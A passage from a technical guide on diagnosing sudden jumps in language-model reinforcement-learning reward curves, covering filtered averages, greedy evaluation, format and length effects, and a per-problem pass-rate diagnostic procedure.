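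The average greedy score jumps only if many problems cross the threshold at about the same time. Otherwise it rises gradually. Training reward comes from sampled rollouts, so greedy decoding can affect only separate evaluation curves, such as those of Ma and colleagues, who ran one greedy attempt per problem. Repeating a greedy evaluation does not help much, because, as *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out, near-identical repeats don't show how precisely the test measures the average.

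### An average over the groups that remain

Runs with dynamic sampling train only on mixed groups, and some may log the average reward of those groups alone. If all problems have pass rate $p$, this average is

$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

If the logged reward leaves out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then with groups of eight, a pass rate of 0.1% appears as 12.5%, and one of 99% as 87.1%. This filter therefore makes a real jump look smaller. It can also create a false jump, because turning it on at a pass rate of 0.1% would raise the logged reward to 12.5% at once.

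When problems differ in difficulty, the logged reward can fall while the model improves. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 50% and half have 1%. The filtered average is 47%. If the model then learns to solve the easier half every time, those problems drop out of the batch. The filtered average falls to 13%, although the average over the whole dataset rises from 25.5% to 50.5%.

He and colleagues kept only mixed groups in their training batches, so their training accuracy may not equal the average over the dataset. At the start of each stage, they also removed problems that the model had fully solved, which lowers the average even though the model hasn't changed.

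### A procedure for diagnosing a jump

Most of these causes leave different traces in the pass rates of single problems, so a developer can separate them with a fixed evaluation.

1. Before training, choose a few hundred problems, some from the training set and some held out, and never change or filter this selection.
2. Save checkpoints often enough that several fall within the jump.
3. Sample 64 rollouts per problem at every checkpoint, with the same prompt and temperature and a length limit far above the one in training.
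4. Plot the shares of all-wrong, mixed and all-right problems, counting only full solutions as correct.
5. Plot the pass rate of each problem over time, and a histogram of all pass rates at each checkpoint.
6. Record separately how many rollouts have a valid format, how many exceed the training limit, and how many are correct under a lenient checker.

For 200 problems and 20 checkpoints, this takes 256,000 rollouts. The last item needs no further sampling. It involves rescoring stored answers with a second checker, as in Lyu's comparison, and counting tokens to find which rollouts the training limit would have cut off.

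In a hypothetical example, accuracy on 100 problems rises from 10% to 50%. In case A, the model at first always solves 10 problems and never solves the other 90, then starts always solving 40 of those 90. In case B, the pass rate on every problem rises from 10% to 50%.

| | All-wrong | Mixed | All-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, before | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Case A, after | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Case B, before | 0 | 100 | 0 |
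| Case B, after | 0 | 100 | 0 |

*Expected number of problems, with 64 rollouts each.*

The two average curves could be identical, but the histograms differ. In case A, the histogram has spikes at 0% and 100%, and 40 problems move from the first to the second. In case B, it has a single hump that moves from 10% to 50%, with some width due to sampling error.

The histogram in Case A would be the same whether the model learned to solve 40 new problems or was already reaching the correct answers and only began to put them in the right place. The procedure therefore records format and length separately.

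| Cause | Pass rates of single problems | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate flips | Problems go from all-wrong to all-right, and few are mixed at any time | Lenient accuracy rises too |
| The same gain on every problem | Most problems stay mixed | The histogram moves as one hump |
| Answer format | Rise together, each towards its level under the lenient checker | Lenient accuracy stays flat |
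| Partial credit | Barely change | Average reward rises without them |
| Length limit | Change little at the generous limit | Fewer rollouts exceed the training limit |
| Small test set | No lasting change | The jump shrinks with more rollouts or problems |
| Greedy decoding | Rise gradually | Only the greedy score jumps |
| Filtered average | Do not match the logged reward | The average over all groups has a different shape |

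Counting gains and losses separately also helps, because a net change can hide both. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports one run in which a model learned 27 of 175 problems and lost 19 others.

Several causes can act together. In Tan's multi-attempt run, valid JSON came first, then programs that compiled, and finally a smaller rise in verified programs. Rescoring can estimate how much each cause contributed to the curve, but only a second run with one part of the reward changed can show what would have happened without a given cause. Chang and colleagues did such a run, removing the marker requirement.
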